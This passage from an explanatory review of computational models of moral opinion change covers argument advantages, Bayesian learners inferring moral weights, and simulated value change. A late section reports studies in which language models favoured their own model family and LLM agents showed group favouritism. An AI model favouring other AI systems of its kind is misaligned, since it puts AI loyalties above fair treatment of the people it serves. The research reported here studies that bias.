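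They measured argument advantages by asking 965 people in Greece and the United States to rate how well various arguments could justify each side of an issue, from 0 (not at all applicable) to 1 (very applicable). If the harm, fairness and liberty arguments for a practice have average ratings of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9, and those against it 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, the means for the two sides are 0.7 and 0.2, so acceptance has an advantage of 0.5. Greeks and Americans gave almost identical ratings. For 48 of the societies, they also had a measure of "moral liberalness", which is how much more people there rely on individualizing than on binding foundations.

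| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Views change in similar ways in different societies | Correlations of 0.57 to 0.95 between two halves of the societies, over 300 random splits |
| The pattern of change is stable over time | Correlation of 0.66 between an earlier and a later period, on 25 issues |
| Argument advantage predicts the direction and speed of change | Correlations of 0.87 on ten issues in the values surveys, 0.54 on 15 issues in the Social Survey Programme and 0.63 on all 33 |
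| More morally liberal societies had already moved further when the surveys began | Supported (coefficient 1.10, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 1.45) |
| Views change faster in more morally liberal societies | Supported, but less firmly (coefficient 0.17, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.32) |

The researchers preregistered only the test of argument advantage, on the sets of 10 and 15 issues. It is also the most important test, because any steady worldwide trend, whatever its cause, would produce similar changes in different societies and periods.

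The theory succeeded mainly on issues where one side had a clear advantage, a pattern the overall correlation of 0.63 doesn't show. Views moved in the predicted direction on 18 of the 22 issues with an advantage of at least 0.18, but on only one of the other 11, respect for parents. Those misses are limited evidence against the theory, because some of the changes were tiny and a small advantage is easy to measure wrongly. Many of the issues with a clear advantage concern sex and the family. The surveys cover homosexuality and premarital sex twice each and abortion three times, so there are fewer than 33 independent tests.

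### People who discuss politics more

If discussion drives the change, liberals who often discuss politics should hold advantaged views more often than liberals who rarely discuss it. Conservatives who often discuss politics should differ little from those who rarely do, because arguments on both sides move them equally.

In *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022) looked for this pattern in two American surveys, one of 4,395 people on 81 moral issues and the other of 17,653 people on 27. In both surveys, liberals who discussed politics one standard deviation more often had 13% higher odds of holding the advantaged view, enough to raise a 50% share to 53%. The link was stronger on issues where the advantage was larger. Among conservatives, there was no link in the smaller survey, and in the larger one those who talked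 more had about 6% lower odds of holding that view.

The theory fits the conservative result, but only because it allows for a small effect in either direction, depending on how often talkative conservatives talk to liberals. The liberal result is stronger evidence, though it comes from comparing different people at one time. Committed liberals may both talk about politics more and be especially likely to hold the views that define liberalism. Most of those views have a large advantage, so this would produce the same pattern without any persuasion.

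### Other causes of the same trends

Haidt would object that arguments can't explain much because moral judgements come mainly from intuition. Strimling and colleagues reply that arguments need to persuade people only occasionally, as long as they consistently favour one side, and that it is unclear why intuitions would shift a whole population in any direction. But personal experience could cause such a shift. As more gay people come out, more of their relatives and colleagues have a reason to reconsider their views, even if nobody gives them an argument. This effect would be strong on gay rights, where the argument advantage is also largest, so it would be hard to separate the two effects using the polls.

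Laws and leaders also influence moral views. In their forecasts, Strimling and colleagues treated court rulings and politicians' statements as passing events whose effects become small over decades compared with the constant force of arguments. This is reasonable for a speech but less convincing for a ruling that legalises same-sex marriage, because the law stays in force and a generation grows up with it.

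Growing wealth might also explain the trends. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that as societies become richer and more secure, people care less about material security and more about self-expression and individual rights. Similarly, Enke, Polborn and Wu (2022) propose in *Morals as Luxury Goods and Political Polarization* that voters give moral concerns more weight relative to material ones as their incomes rise. Strimling and colleagues argue that no such theory has yet explained why opinion changes faster on some issues than on others. Wealth and arguments could also work together. If security turns people into moral liberals, q rises and the model's trends speed up.

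The media could also change opinion. In moral argument theory, the media are one place where people hear arguments, but programmes may also change views just by making some ways of life familiar. In their study of how often people discuss politics, Eriksson and colleagues controlled for education and for how often people followed the news. These controls account for differences between individuals, but not for the effect of living in a society whose programmes have changed over a generation.

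A decline in traditional authority is harder to rule out as an explanation. In the 94 societies, views that binding arguments favour tended to lose support. The correlation was −0.65, about as strong as the positive correlation for individualizing arguments. Strimling and colleagues take this as evidence for the theory. But if people were losing respect for religion and tradition for reasons unrelated to debate, views based on them would also lose support, and the opposing views would gain it. Individualizing arguments usually favour those opposing views, so the correlations would look much the same.

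### Harm arguments as a tactic

The theory takes arguments as given, but people choose which arguments to use. *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes seven studies of this choice by Thekla Morgenroth and colleagues, with 3,431 Americans. Supporters and opponents of decriminalising sex work both said that harm was very important to their position, but how much people cared about harm in general did not predict which side they were on. Caring about fairness predicted support, and caring about purity predicted opposition. The results for abortion were similar.

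People also adjusted their reasons to suit their conclusions. Opponents of decriminalisation rated harm as highly important after reading that sex work increases it. When people read claims about harm that contradicted their position, they gave harm less weight and emphasised other considerations, such as fairness or purity.

This doesn't refute the theory, because an insincere argument can still persuade the person who hears it. The theory even gets some support from the finding that Republicans and Democrats both thought harm arguments would convince political opponents better than arguments from fairness or purity, which suggests that they see harm as common ground. But if both sides can find a harm argument whenever they need one, the advantage of these arguments may be smaller than it looks, or may change as campaigners learn what works. And if listeners play harm down whenever it counts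 against their position, fewer of them will change their minds.

The two sides may also disagree about who is being harmed. According to PsyPost's *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality*, Kubin and colleagues propose that liberals and conservatives both care about harm but see different groups as vulnerable. In an abortion debate, one person may think of the woman and another of the fetus. Eriksson and colleagues' results partly address this possibility, because the argument advantages they calculated from liberals' answers and from conservatives' answers correlated at 0.92. But they asked which arguments apply to each side, and someone can recognise that an opponent's argument is about harm yet remain unmoved because she thinks the harm falls on someone else.

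### When people listen to their own side

In the two equations, every agent is equally likely to hear from any other. Suppose instead that a share h of each agent's conversations are with its own group and only the rest are with people picked at random. The change among conservatives becomes

change in c = ds · (1 − h)q(l − c)

With h = 0.8, conservatives follow liberals at a fifth of the speed for any given gap. With h = 1, conservatives never follow and liberals move towards 100% alone, so a gap that would have been temporary becomes permanent. Eriksson and colleagues partly allowed for this when they modelled discussion frequency, by assuming that people who have more discussions have them mostly with their own side.

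*Simulating Political Polarization as a Function of Uncertain Inference and Signaling* (Pedersen and Moore, 2023) replaces random mixing with a grid of about 1,900 agents, each with up to eight neighbours. Each agent is permanently liberal or conservative, but the others can't see which. The modellers drew its starting weights on five moral foundations from the questionnaire scores of real liberals or conservatives.

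Agents guess who is on their side from moral signals, which are the last five moral choices that each neighbour has made. They count the edits needed to turn the neighbour's list of choices into their own:

similarity = (choices in both lists − edits) / choices in both lists

Two lists of five that differ by two edits have a similarity of (10 − 2)/10 = 0.8. In the main results, an agent treats a neighbour as part of its own side if their similarity is at least 0.7, because agents guessed identities most accurately at that setting.

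An agent sometimes has to choose between two foundations, such as loyalty and fairness. If its weights on them differ by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 5, it picks the one with the higher weight. If the weights are closer than that, the agent is in conflict and either copies the neighbours it believes to be on its side, picks at random, or "disengages", acting without regard to either value. The choice then changes its weights, as do neighbours it has counted as on its side for at least two rounds. Agents with fewer than five such neighbours move to another place on the grid, and agents in conflict may also move.

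Clusters of agents with the same identity formed quickly and lasted, even though the agents often had neighbours from the other side and nearly all of them saw each dilemma the same way. Liberals formed larger and more uniform clusters. Conservatives disengaged more often, and they were also in conflict more often because they give the five foundations similar weights.

Agents in Pedersen and Moore's model never hear an argument, so a view's argument advantage has no effect. Conservatives in the model have no reason to follow liberals, and the population has no reason to move in one direction for decades. In American polls, both groups have moved mostly the same way, which is evidence that copying is not the whole explanation. But unlike moral argument theory, the model includes the way people use a moral statement to work out whose side the speaker is on. A conservative who hears a fairness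 argument as a sign that the speaker is a liberal may stop listening before its content has any effect. Pedersen and Moore compared their results with earlier findings about liberals and conservatives but did not fit the model to data on how individuals change.

### Can a trend reverse?

Adding the two equations together, with each group weighted by its size, gives the change in the whole population:

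change in p = ds · q · a · l(1 − p)

None of these factors can be negative, so total support for the advantaged view never falls, although support within one group can. Suppose that the groups are equal in size, a is 0.1, ds is 0.1, and 90% of liberals but only 30% of conservatives hold the advantaged view. In the next step, support falls by 2.6 points among liberals, because they hear so many conservatives, and rises by 3.0 points among conservatives. Total support rises by 0.2 points, even though a poll of liberals alone would show a decline.

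Real polls also reflect sampling error and events, so Strimling and colleagues expect short dips within a long rise. Views that rest on binding arguments can gain support for a while, according to Stockholm University, but lose it over time. Censorship would stop a trend without reversing it, because if nobody hears any arguments, d is 0 and nobody changes their view. Strimling similarly told Nautilus that an argument advantage has an effect only if people are discussing the issue.

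A lasting fall in support for an advantaged view must therefore have a cause outside the equations. The clearest case in the 94-society study is the fall in support for giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens. This view had an advantage of 0.47, one of the largest in the study, yet the odds of supporting it fell by about a fifth per decade. Strimling and colleagues suggest that as the number of migrants grew, people worried more about the social and economic consequences, which the list of moral arguments did not cover.

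That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. The advantage itself may also have changed. If people came to believe that immigration was hurting poorer citizens, both sides would have harm and fairness arguments, and the advantage of equal rights would shrink or even pass to the opposite view. Researchers could check this by measuring the advantage repeatedly and seeing whether it changes before opinion does. Strimling and colleagues measured it only once, after most of the change in opinion had happened.

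## Learners that infer moral principles from the people around them

*Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) models how affection for one person can change a general principle. For example, a father may drop his objection to gay relationships because his son comes out, a change that moral argument theory does not account for. The paper also models an earlier stage, in which children learn whom to care about, and how much, by watching the adults around them. As in the São Paulo models, agents have moral weights, but the weights apply to kinds of relationship instead of moral foundations.

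### Whose welfare counts

Let Rⱼ be the welfare that person j gets from an outcome. A purely selfish agent i values the outcome at Rᵢ. An agent with some concern for others values it at

Uᵢ = (1 − γᵢ)Rᵢ + γᵢ(αᵢ₁R₁ + αᵢ₂R₂ + …)

where the sum in brackets runs over everyone else. The number γᵢ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about others as against itself, and αᵢⱼ is the weight it gives to person j. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call this utility recursive because one person's utility includes other people's. Feeding the results back into the formula would produce agents who also care about the people their friends care about, but the simulations stop after one round.

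An agent with a separate α for each person would not know how to treat someone new. The model therefore builds α from principles:

αᵢⱼ = φᵢⱼ + the sum of agent i's weights on every principle that covers person j

The six principles cover oneself, kin, one's own group, all people, people with whom one exchanges help (direct reciprocity) and members of a wider cooperative community (indirect reciprocity). Their weights sum to 1, and γ is 1 minus the weight on oneself. The term φ stands for any feeling about a particular person that the principles don't explain, such as love or hatred.

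Suppose a woman's weights are 0.5 on herself, 0.3 on kin, 0.1 on her own group and 0.1 on all people, and φ is 0 for everyone. Her brother is kin, a member of her group and a person, so his α is 0.5. A foreign stranger's α is 0.1. Without losing any welfare herself, she can give 10 units of welfare either to her brother or to each of four foreign strangers. Helping her brother is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.5 to her, and helping the strangers is worth 0.5 × 0.1 × 40 = 2, so she leans towards her brother. She would lean towards the strangers if there were six of them, or three if they belonged to her own group.

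Agents usually pick the better option. The probability comes from the same formula as in Maier and colleagues' learning model, with β in place of τ. The simulations set β to 5, so the chance that she helps her brother is 1 / (1 + e^(−5 × 0.5)), or 92%.

### Inferring weights from choices

A child has to infer people's weights from what they do. Suppose a girl thinks her uncle is either a family-first person, who would help a relative over strangers 90% of the time, or an impartial one, who would do so 30% of the time. She gives each possibility a probability of 50%, then sees him help a relative over strangers. Using Bayes' theorem, she multiplies each probability by how often that kind of person would make this choice, which gives 0.45 and 0.15, and rescales the results to sum to 1. She is now 75% sure that he puts family first, and seeing a second such choice would make her 90% sure.

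*Hierarchical* inference adds a group average above the individuals. The girl assumes that the weights of people in the same group cluster around this average, and she estimates it together with the individual weights. If most of the neighbours she has watched put family first, she might start at 80% for a neighbour she has never seen. A single choice would then raise this to 92%.

The simulated learner does the same with a continuous range of weights instead of two types of person. It can see who is related to whom and who belongs to which group, but has to infer the two kinds of reciprocal relationship.

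Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the learner on a society of 20 agents in two equal groups, each agent with one relative. The learner watched 500, 1,000 or 2,000 choices, in which an agent either decided whether to give up welfare so that another gained more or chose which of two agents to benefit. The amounts were different every time, and most of the choices came from the learner's relative and its own group. The learner soon estimated these agents' weights well and worked out who belonged to the cooperative community. It was slower and less accurate at inferring direct reciprocity, and remained unsure about the other group's weights.

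The principles greatly reduce how much the learner has to infer, since 20 agents have 380 separate α's between them but only six weights each. Still, 500 choices is an average of 25 per person, which is not obviously "sparse", the word Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use. The learner is also given the six principles and the exact welfare each option would bring to each person, information no child starts with. The simulations show that a learner with this information can solve the problem, but they are not evidence that children solve it this way.

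### Adopting the weights of people one values

A learner that has inferred other people's principles must still choose its own, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose two rules for doing so. In the first, *external alignment*, the learner sets its weights as close as possible to those of the people it values. It does this by minimising the squared differences between its weights and each other person's, with each multiplied by how much it values that person.

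The solution is an average of other people's weights, with each person counted in proportion to α, how much the learner values them. If a girl values her mother at 3 and her uncle at 1, and their weights on kin are 0.6 and 0.2, hers becomes (3 × 0.6 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.5. This is DeGroot averaging applied to principles, except that the learner's moral weights also determine whom it listens to. A girl who at first values only her mother may adopt her mother's concern for their group, which leads her to value the neighbours too and start averaging in their weights. In the simulations, learners strongly attached to their caregiver ended up with nearly the caregiver's weights, while weakly attached learners ended up near the group average.

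Inferring moral principles helps a learner judge new cases more than copying opinions does. A boy who copies the opinion that his uncle was right to hire a cousin has learned nothing about whether to rescue one cousin or two strangers from a fire. If he has inferred how much weight his uncle gives to relatives and strangers, he can work out an answer. He can also infer the wrong weights. Someone who is kind to a few members of another group may be impartial, or may just like those few people, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues mention the excuse "Some of my best friends are black!"

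External alignment averages other people's weights, so if nobody in a society gives all people a weight above 0.1, no child will learn to do so this way. A moral exemplar with impartial weights can widen the range. When Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues introduced one, the society's average weights shifted within a generation, and shifted further when the exemplar influenced 75% of agents rather than 25%. The shift then stopped growing unless later generations also learned from the exemplar, for example through stories. A demagogue could narrow people's concern in the same way. This does not explain where the exemplar's own values came from.

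### One friend from the excluded group

The second rule, *internal alignment*, can produce weights that nobody in the society has yet. The learner compares how much it values each person, feelings included, with how much it would value them based on its principles alone. It then picks the weights that minimize the squared differences.

Suppose a woman knows five people in her own group and five outside it. She puts a weight of 0.4 on herself, 0.6 on her own group and 0 on all people, so each outsider's α is 0. Then she befriends one of the outsiders, with φ = 1. She now values the five outsiders at 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and the single number closest to all five is their average, 0.2. Only the principle covering all people applies to outsiders, so her weight on it rises to 0.2. Each outsider's α is now 0.2, including the four for whom she has no particular feeling. Her weight on her own group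 falls to 0.4, so she still values its members at 0.6.

If she repeats the adjustment from her new weights, the weight on all people rises to 0.4 and then 0.6, and the weight on her own group falls to zero. External alignment can limit this shift, because she also averages in the weights of people who haven't changed.

The effect shrinks as the sum includes more people. The simulated society has ten outsiders for each agent. With 50 outsiders, the first step would raise her weight on all people by only 0.02. In a country of millions, one friendship would have almost no effect unless people count only those they know.

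Which principle gains weight also depends on whom the learner becomes attached to. In the simulations, attachment to a member of the learner's own group moved weight from kin to the group. Attachment to an outsider in the cooperative community moved it to indirect reciprocity. If the outsider was not in that community (a "sinner", as Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues put it), the learner could remove the inconsistency only by giving a high weight to all people. Their example is Huckleberry Finn, who grows fond of Jim, a man escaping slavery, and stops treating race as a limit on whom he cares about. Hatred had the reverse effect, so an impartial learner who came to hate one member of its own group put its weight on kin and direct reciprocity instead.

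### From one friendship to a society

To study longer periods, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues had each generation of learners watch the previous one, infer its weights and set their own by both rules. If a friend makes a man more impartial, he acts differently, and children who value him partly adopt his new weights without meeting the friend.

The society started with most of its weight on kin and group. In each generation, some agents formed an attachment to one more person, picked at random. When 5% of agents did so, very little changed. At 15%, the broad principles took over completely, but only after many generations. At 25%, they were dominant after three. In a society of 20, these percentages are one, three and five agents. Only about half of the attachments crossed between the groups, so two or three new attachments to outsiders per generation were enough to make the broad principles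 dominant.

The change was much slower when agents formed attachments mostly to people they already dealt with, who were rarely outsiders. Even at 25%, the broad principles took about ten generations to overtake the narrow ones. Without internal alignment, the weights hardly moved at any of the three rates.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also started a society with impartial principles and let its members form attachments mainly within their own groups. The society's principles didn't narrow, which they call a "moral ratchet effect". They explain that impartial principles already cover members of one's own group, so these friendships create no inconsistency. The formula doesn't quite support this, since φ is always added to what the principles give, whoever the friend is. The effect may therefore depend on details such as the requirement that the weights sum to 1. They also tested it only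 against friendship. Their simulations of single learners show that hatred can narrow an impartial set of weights, so the principles of a society with enough hostile encounters might well narrow too.

### What the modellers fix by hand

Moral change in this model starts when a learner forms an attachment, but the model doesn't simulate how attachments form. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that they could come from love, empathy, stories or arguments, but represent all of these by setting φ themselves. In their simulations of single learners, they set φ to 1, which is as much weight as all the principles together could give another person. In the field experiments on personal stories, by contrast, attitudes changed only slightly.

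The model's agents also never argue about a principle. An argument could change an agent's weights only by changing how that agent feels about someone. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that a future learner could treat a remark such as "Family comes first!" as information about the order of the speaker's weights, but the remark would still give the learner no reason to agree.

The father in the opening example could instead decide that his son is an exception, love him less, or live with the inconsistency. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues discuss all three responses, but their agents can only change their weights, so the simulations probably exaggerate how often affection for one person changes a principle.

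The model's principles never change. If the woman who gave up meat had done so out of love for a pet pig, the model could record that love but could not extend it to other pigs, because no principle covers animals. According to Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, a learner with too few built-in principles learns slowly and generalises badly, while one with too many constraints may be unable to represent what people value. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) compared hand-written principles with a neural network that learned its own from people's choices. The network avoids the modeller's restrictions, but its principles are spread across the interactions of several layers, which makes them harder to interpret.

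*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) argues that people care about far more than their choices can show, and that a learner should also infer a person's values from their other values. For example, a learner that knows a woman loves her dog might infer that she would object to dogfighting, even if it has never seen her face that choice.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues mention the rapid change in attitudes to same-sex marriage as something to explain, but the largest gap in their evidence is that they did not fit the model to polls or follow real people who made a new friend. The model makes an unusual prediction that could be tested. Someone who grows to love a member of one excluded group should put more weight on all people, and so care more about members of other excluded groups whom she has never met. The simulations included only two groups,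 so they could not distinguish this effect from a change in attitude toward one group.

### Tests of the inference

Later studies have mostly tested whether a learner can infer from people's choices how much weight they give to different moral considerations. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) used data from the Moral Machine, a website that asks people whom a driverless car should spare in a crash. They recovered individual preferences and group norms through hierarchical inference, but tested the model's predictions only on data from the same website. They did not show that someone's principles about car crashes carry over to other decisions, although that is the main advantage claimed for learning principles.

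People seem to make similar inferences. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025), 83 students watched four computer players choose between ways of splitting payoffs and predicted their next choices. One player maximised the total payoff, one maximised its own, one tried to get ahead of the other person and one tried to lose. A Bayesian learner fit the students' predictions best, with an error score of 5,811. It kept a probability for every combination of two weights, one on the player's own payoff and one on the other person's. The best of more than 15,000 models that sorted players into a few fixed types scored about 8,470, and models that ignored either past beliefs or new evidence scored over 10,000.

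This is good evidence that people infer graded weights from choices. However, the players had no relatives or groups, so the experiment did not test the upper level of the hierarchy. It also measured only what students believed about others, not whether they adopted any of the weights they inferred.

*Culturally-attuned AI* describes AI agents that learned how altruistic to be from people's behaviour in a game. The researchers recruited 190 White and 110 Latino residents of the United States to play a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which players could help someone else. They trained agents on each group's choices using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), an earlier version of the study, compares such an agent to a child who picks up the values of the culture it grows up in. According to the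 University of Washington (2025), the agents trained on Latino players' choices were more altruistic in the game and in a separate scenario about giving money to someone in need.

The second scenario matters most because moves copied from the kitchen would not help an agent there. But both groups came from the same country, and the agents faced no conflict between values. The agents also have nothing like internal alignment, so they can pass on a group's values but not revise them.

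### Do language models learn this way?

In *Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025), language models play hunter-gatherers whose moral concern extends to themselves, to kin, to those who return it, or to everyone. These kinds of concern resemble the 2017 principles, but the prompt assigns them and children inherit them unchanged. The society's morals can therefore change only because some agents survive and reproduce more than others, whereas Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' society changes without such selection because its members learn. Across 20 runs, agents who cared about everyone or about those who reciprocate survived most consistently, and selfish agents did badly.

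Researchers can also use weights to describe how language models behave. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fitted a model of polite speech in which a speaker balances competing goals. They found that the balance shifted predictably when a prompt told the language model to prioritise one goal. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) measured how often language models showed concern for another model's welfare. The rates differed by up to 13 percentage points depending on whether the recipient came from the same model family. Claude and Gemini favoured their own family, while Grok showed less concern for another Grok. A preference for one's own family could reflect either a weight on the group or greater trust, and the 2017 learner would face the same ambiguity.

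*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) is the closest test of how such weights arise. Agents in two arbitrarily named groups read a scripted history of ten rounds in which everyone had divided points, then made their own allocations, with the option of keeping points. On all 15 OpenAI models, agents favoured whichever group their fellow members had favoured, even when that was the other group. They showed almost no favouritism when everyone had split points evenly. In societies that produced their own history, most models also extended the favouritism to strangers who carried a group's label. This resembles the upper level of the hierarchy, where a learner infers a group's pattern and applies it to people it has never met. But Chen interprets it more simply as conformity to observed behaviour, and the agents could have behaved this way without inferring any principle.

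The agents responded to individuals' behaviour but mostly didn't generalise from one person to a whole group. When a member of their own group had been stingy to them and an outsider generous, 11 of the 15 models favoured the outsider, and only the four smallest stuck with the group. If a member of their group won a prize and shared it, agents on all but the two smallest models treated the group's other members almost exactly as before. If a member cheated, agents on 14 models gave the cheater nothing but hardly changed how they treated the rest. Internal alignment predicts that a strong feeling about one person will affect how the learner treats others like her. These agents showed little sign of this, but reading that a groupmate shared a prize is a weak substitute for Huck's friendship with Jim, and neither of these two tests included an outsider to whom the agent had become attached.

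## Agents that revise their values when new moral problems arise

Agents that assign weights to a fixed list of moral considerations cannot add new ones, so a society of such agents that starts with no concern for the environment could never acquire it. In *Modelling Value Change* (2024), de Wildt and van de Poel describe a simulation in which values can appear and disappear. They built it at Delft University of Technology to explore a philosophical theory and did not compare its results with data.

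### Values as tools

The theory comes from *Understanding Technology‑Induced Value Change* (van de Poel and Kudina, 2022), which draws on the American philosopher John Dewey. In this theory, values are tools for judging situations. People carry them over from earlier experience and partly share them with their society. Values may change when people meet what Dewey called an indeterminate situation, in which something feels wrong but their existing values don't help them resolve it. New technologies often create such situations.

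Van de Poel and Kudina illustrate three kinds of value change with Jane, who is very hungry and has four slices of bread to share with her brother Bob. Her first impulse is to eat all four, but she also values justice. After some thought, she decides that justice allows her to take three, because she is hungrier than Bob. If she reinterprets justice only for this meal, the change is *value dynamism*. If she and many others keep reaching similar conclusions, until their society understands justice as sharing according to need, it is *value adaptation*. *Value emergence* could happen in a society that has no value of justice or sharing. People who go without food get angry, and anyone might be the next to go hungry, so some people try sharing. If it works, others copy them and start to apply the idea to other goods.

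Real cases are harder to classify. When Google introduced its camera-equipped glasses in 2013, it promised wearers control over their own data. This idea of privacy didn't help the people around them, who couldn't tell whether they were being filmed and had to work out what privacy required on a date or in a locker room. Van de Poel and Kudina see this mainly as dynamism, but also as adaptation to the extent that it affected the wider debate about digital privacy. Their example of emergence is sustainability, although they trace similar concerns back to Plato.

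On this theory, values change mainly because people face new problems, and less because their beliefs and desires change. The problems act a little like the outside pull in the extended Hegselmann–Krause rule, since they arise whatever people think. But they do not pull towards a fixed point, because each solution can create another problem, so values may never settle.

### From a technology to a new value

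The simulated society has various needs, such as energy, and technologies that can meet them. Values belong to the society as a whole, and each has a level of importance. The simulation repeats these steps:

1. An agent chooses a technology to meet a need. It prefers technologies that the society's values make acceptable and that agents have often used before.
2. Using the technology may make a moral problem worse. Each problem has a severity from 0 to 10.
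3. Once its severity passes a first threshold, the problem exists, and a society with a matching value can recognise it. A society without one recognises the problem only when its severity passes a second, higher threshold.
4. An agent responds to a recognised problem in one of three ways. Value dynamism raises the importance of the matching value for a while, and value adaptation raises it permanently. In both cases, the agent creates the value if the society doesn't have it. The third response is innovation, an attempt to create a technology that fits the society's values.
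5. The society gradually forgets values whose problems have not occurred for some time.

De Wildt and van de Poel give the example of a society that values safety and reliability, and therefore burns coal instead of using nuclear power. Suppose the two thresholds are 3 and 7. If the society valued sustainability, it could recognise the environmental damage from coal at a severity of 3. It doesn't yet hold that value, so the damage grows to 7 before anyone responds and sustainability becomes a value. Coal is now less acceptable, and the society may switch to nuclear power or invent wind turbines. The turbines may cause noise, which starts the process again.

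Societies differ in six settings. Three control how likely agents are to choose each response. Two more range from 0 to 100. *Openness to change* controls how fast values change and how likely agents are to find new technologies, and *value memory* controls how long unused values last. The last setting is the size of sudden changes in needs, which represent shocks such as a drought that makes food more urgent.

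Values emerge more easily in the model than in life. Each value has properties that match it to certain problems, so agents never have to work out which value a problem calls for. A real society troubled by coal smoke might come to care more about public health, future generations or the rights of people who live near power stations. The simulation leaves out this choice between values, which is much of what Dewey meant by inquiry.

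### What happened in the runs

De Wildt and van de Poel wanted the model to reproduce four phenomena. Societies have fairly stable values. They differ in how open they are to change, which affects how they cope with shocks. They sometimes go through moral revolutions, in which the importance of values changes greatly in a short time. And they can get stuck with a technology that their own values condemn, a form of technological *lock-in*.

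They ran the model 7,168 times with different combinations of settings. The number comes from a standard sampling formula, 512 × (2 × 6 + 2), where 6 is the number of settings. For some outcomes, they then used a search algorithm to find the ranges of settings that produced them. The table shows their first six predictions.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Societies without stable values handle moral problems badly | Largely supported: when value memory was below 20, societies mostly noticed problems only once they were severe, and total severity was higher |
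| Societies that resist change cope worse with shocks | Supported: the worst runs combined openness of 31 or less with changes in needs of 2.3 or more, on a scale up to 4 |
| Open societies solve more problems but also create more | Supported: they had fewer recognised problems, but more unrecognised and more new ones |
| Moral revolutions are likelier when problems are numerous or severe | Supported for numbers: an average of 7,242 problems before a revolution, compared with 5,549 overall |
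| Moral revolutions are likelier after external shocks | Supported: stronger shocks produced more revolutions |
| Moral revolutions are likelier in societies with few values | Supported: there were often only two values just before a revolution |

Some of these results follow almost directly from the rules. A society that quickly forgets its values notices problems late because it has to wait for them to pass the second threshold. Openness to change is defined partly as the ability to find new technologies, which helps when needs change suddenly. Because the same setting also controls how fast values change, the result can't show whether moral flexibility helps at all. The balance between the good and bad effects of openness was harder to predict. Total severity fell only slightly as openness rose.

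The revolutions in the model also differ from the ones philosophers describe. In Robert Baker's account, which de Wildt and van de Poel cite, dissenters start a moral revolution by pointing out problems that the old morality can't handle. The model has no dissenters and uses the number of problems in their place. Its agents also cannot reject a value, whereas in the sexual revolution, one of de Wildt and van de Poel's own examples, many people rejected rules that others were still actively defending. The agents can only raise a value's importance, which falls again when a temporary increase ends or the society forgets the value.

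### Getting stuck with a bad technology

The seventh prediction was that value change combined with little innovation would lead to lock-in. The runs did not confirm this. Lock-in occurred under three combinations of responses, two of which included a high rate of innovation.

| Lock-ins | Innovation | Value dynamism | Value adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few short ones | High | High | Low |
| Several larger ones | High | Low | High |
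| Many short ones | Low | High | Low |

De Wildt and van de Poel attribute the short lock-ins to value dynamism letting a society escape until its values return to their old importance and the lock-in reappears. This is hard to reconcile with their rules, under which raising a value's importance makes technologies less acceptable. A simpler explanation is that value dynamism causes the short lock-ins. It makes a technology unacceptable for a while, and agents with no acceptable alternative keep using it until the value loses importance again. Value adaptation makes the technology permanently unacceptable, so the lock-in lasts until someone invents a replacement. This would account for all three rows.

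The model's agents always switch if an acceptable technology is available. This rules out the best-known kind of lock-in, in which people keep using a technology even though they could switch to another. For example, people still use the QWERTY keyboard, allegedly an inferior layout, because so many have learned it. De Wildt and van de Poel note that they could change the assumption that agents always switch without giving up the theory.

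### Problems that nobody in charge feels

The second threshold is a more serious weakness, because it probably makes the model overstate how reliably societies notice harm to those who have no say in them. De Wildt and van de Poel consider it common sense that a society will recognise a moral problem once it is big enough. This is plausible when the victims can complain, as people who breathe coal smoke can, and as Bob can if Jane takes all the bread. But farmed pigs can't complain, and a society of meat eaters could let the pigs' suffering grow for generations without feeling that anything was wrong.

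In real societies, a few people often notice such harm first and try to persuade the rest. The woman who changed her mind at the slaughterhouse might be one of them. This model can't represent someone like her. All its agents share the society's values, so they never disagree about what matters or need to persuade each other.

### Changing one's mind about people

Agents in the simulation in *Ethics, Prosperity and Society* (Hegde, Agarwal and Rao, 2020) form their own views, but only about one another. Each agent holds an opinion of every other agent, from 0 to 1, starting at 0.5. In most encounters, two neighbours play a game in which each decides how much to cooperate, and they adjust their opinions of each other slightly. In about 5% of encounters, an agent instead gives 20 units of wealth to a neighbour or steals 20 from one. The neighbour and the 80% of the population to whom the act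 is broadcast then raise their opinion of that agent by 0.01 for a gift or lower it by 0.03 for a theft.

An agent must make three gifts for every theft to keep its reputation steady, leaving aside the effects of the cooperation game. Agents cooperate less with those their neighbours think badly of. With these settings, the less ethical agents were richer at first, but the more ethical ones overtook them after 88 rounds. When gifts changed opinions more than thefts did, the least ethical agents had the most to gain by becoming more generous, but they could not do so because each agent's probability of giving instead of stealing is fixed. Hegde and colleagues leave to future work agents that learn from past encounters, as the participants in the ferry experiment did.

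When an agent in the simulation hears about a theft, it lowers its opinion of the thief but doesn't change its view of theft. The simulation models reputation. To model moral change as well, it would need a second rule for updating the principles behind the agents' judgements.

### What a model without data can show

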